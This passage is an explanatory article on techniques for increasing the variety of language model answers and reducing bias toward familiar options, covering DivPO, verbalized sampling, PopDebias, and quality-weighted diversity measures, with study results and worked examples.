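A developer can also leave the reward alone and change which answers preference training compares. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, developed a method of this kind, called DivPO:

1. The model writes many answers to the same prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The answers with scores near the top form one pool, and those near the bottom form another.
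4. The rarest answer in the top pool becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bottom pool becomes the rejected one.
5. The model trains on these pairs with the usual DPO formula.

Rarity can be defined by low probability under the model, unusual words, or an AI judge's verdict. Using probability, the method almost directly counteracts typicality, but it measures what is typical for the model being trained rather than for a base model.

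Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. When they asked the original model to invent a person, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO produced up to 45.6% more variety in names, cities and occupations than ordinary DPO, and its quality scores were higher. In a second task, the model suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. DivPO increased variety by as much as 74.6%, and its answers won comparisons about as often as those from standard methods.

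These tasks suit the method because any correctly formatted person counted as a valid answer, so favoring rare answers had little chance of introducing mistakes. For film recommendations, DivPO would depend on the reward model's scores to identify good answers. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5 and the top pool accepts answers scoring at least 4.8, which is within 5% of the range from the top. If the reward model takes 0.4 off unfamiliar titles, an answer about *Mirror for a Hero* that deserves a 5 will score 4.6 and miss the pool, however rare it is. DivPO can therefore counter a loss of variety among high-scoring answers, but it can't recover an answer that a biased reward model has scored below the cutoff.

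DivPO worked better, with up to 9% more variety, when the model wrote new answers throughout training than when all the pairs came from the original model. Using new answers should also guard against overshooting, because an answer stops counting as rare once the model gives it often. Generating and scoring these answers takes extra computing.

Newer methods train a model to produce different kinds of answer on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens to the prompt, each standing for a different type of answer. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name, also gives the user a control for sampling varied answers. It preserved variety during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where trying different solutions helps a model learn.

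### Asking for several answers at once

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. The user or program then picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with little variety gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for one joke, it gives a particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for five is a varied set. They prove that a set with accurate probabilities could reproduce the base model's full distribution, but not that models actually give accurate probabilities.

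They compared three prompts across ten models. The table shows variety in meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, and human ratings of how much pairs of answers differed, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities | Human ratings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90, 2.07, 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74, 2.76, 3.06 |
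| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83, 2.93, 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a preference-trained model, it recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. But by the automatic measure, asking for a plain list of answers without probabilities gave about 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. For poems and stories, the probabilities made more difference in human ratings than in the automatic measure, and people rated the plain list as only slightly more varied than separate answers.

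In an independent test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. Asking for several answers clearly helps, but the extra benefit of asking for probabilities is less certain.

The method works better with more capable models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from it as their smaller versions did. The basic version of the method lowered writing quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, especially in the smaller models. In larger models, having the model reason first or give its answers over several turns avoided this loss and improved quality. All versions of the method take more time and computing than asking for a single answer, and quality falls if the prompt asks for too many answers at once.

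A user can ask for still more variety by requesting only answers to which the model assigns a probability below, say, 1%. This is the closest the method comes to targeting familiarity directly.

Variety also improved an objective measure, accuracy on mathematics tests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompt, then trained a small Qwen model on them. The model averaged 27.2% on three tests before training. It averaged 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling.

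### Dividing out fame

PopDebias, from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, corrects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. It treats the probability the model gives each option as the product of a preference for popular names and a belief about which answer is right, then tries to divide out the preference. The idea resembles inverse propensity weighting, with fame in place of the chance of being seen. In practice, the method multiplies each option's probability by a weight:

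weight = 1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

A small regression estimates the bias strength b from inputs such as the model's confidence and the popularity of its chosen option. The researchers fit the regression on a calibration set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the data.

Suppose a model gives a famous wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the correct but obscure answer 0.35, with the rest split between two other options. The famous answer has a popularity score of 1.0 and the correct one has a score of 0.3. If b is 0.5, their weights are 0.5 and 0.85, so the famous answer falls to 0.20 and the correct one falls to about 0.30 and now ranks first. A final step rescales the probabilities and moves them closer together, which lowers the model's confidence but normally leaves the order unchanged.

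PopDebias raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models when every wrong option was more famous than the right one. It raised accuracy by 2.2 points when the right option was the most famous.

The larger figure greatly overstates what the method would achieve elsewhere. In that condition the right answer is always the least famous option, so a program that ignored the question and picked the most obscure name would score 100%, and any penalty on fame pushes the model toward the right answer. PopDebias added 21.5 points to Llama 3 8B's accuracy, even though famous wrong options hadn't lowered it. A fairer test would mix questions so that an option's fame didn't predict whether it was right, then use a single calibration for all of them.

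PopDebias also needs the probability of each option, which most commercial models don't provide, and a popularity score for every name. Its calibration set requires correct answers, which don't exist for questions such as which film to watch. The method hasn't been tested on recommendations, where it would need some other standard, such as which films the user later enjoyed.

### Variety and quality together

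To find out whether a method reduces familiarity bias, researchers have to measure how familiar a model's answers are as well as how much they differ. A model can give many different answers that are all famous. It can also keep repeating an answer that isn't the most famous one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city.

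Researchers also have to check whether the more unusual answers are still good. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more common, is the simplest way to get unusual output. It often fails because acceptable next words are mixed in with unacceptable ones far down the model's ranking, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues found across 14 models. A strict cutoff therefore excludes many good continuations, and a loose one lets in errors.

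The losses multiply over a long answer. If a cutoff removes a tenth of the good continuations at each of 50 steps, the model can still produce only about 0.5% of the good answers. No rule that just keeps the top-ranked words can avoid this trade-off. Less famous recommendations can also be less useful. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 for niche films, its recommendations matched far fewer of the films users had watched.

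Liu and colleagues' measure, diversity coverage, combines the variety of a set of answers with their quality. It adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for a set of that size, so repeated answers add nothing and poor new ones add little. In one comparison, the model that did best overall gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 and coverage of 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each question gave only about 39 distinct answers, but their higher quality raised coverage to 33.0%.

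The result depends on who or what scores quality. Liu and colleagues used a reward model, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for DivPO, and Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge. If these models are also biased toward familiar text, they will score unusual answers too low, and a method that reduced the bias could appear to have lowered quality. For the film recommendations, a better check would be to ask people who have seen both films.
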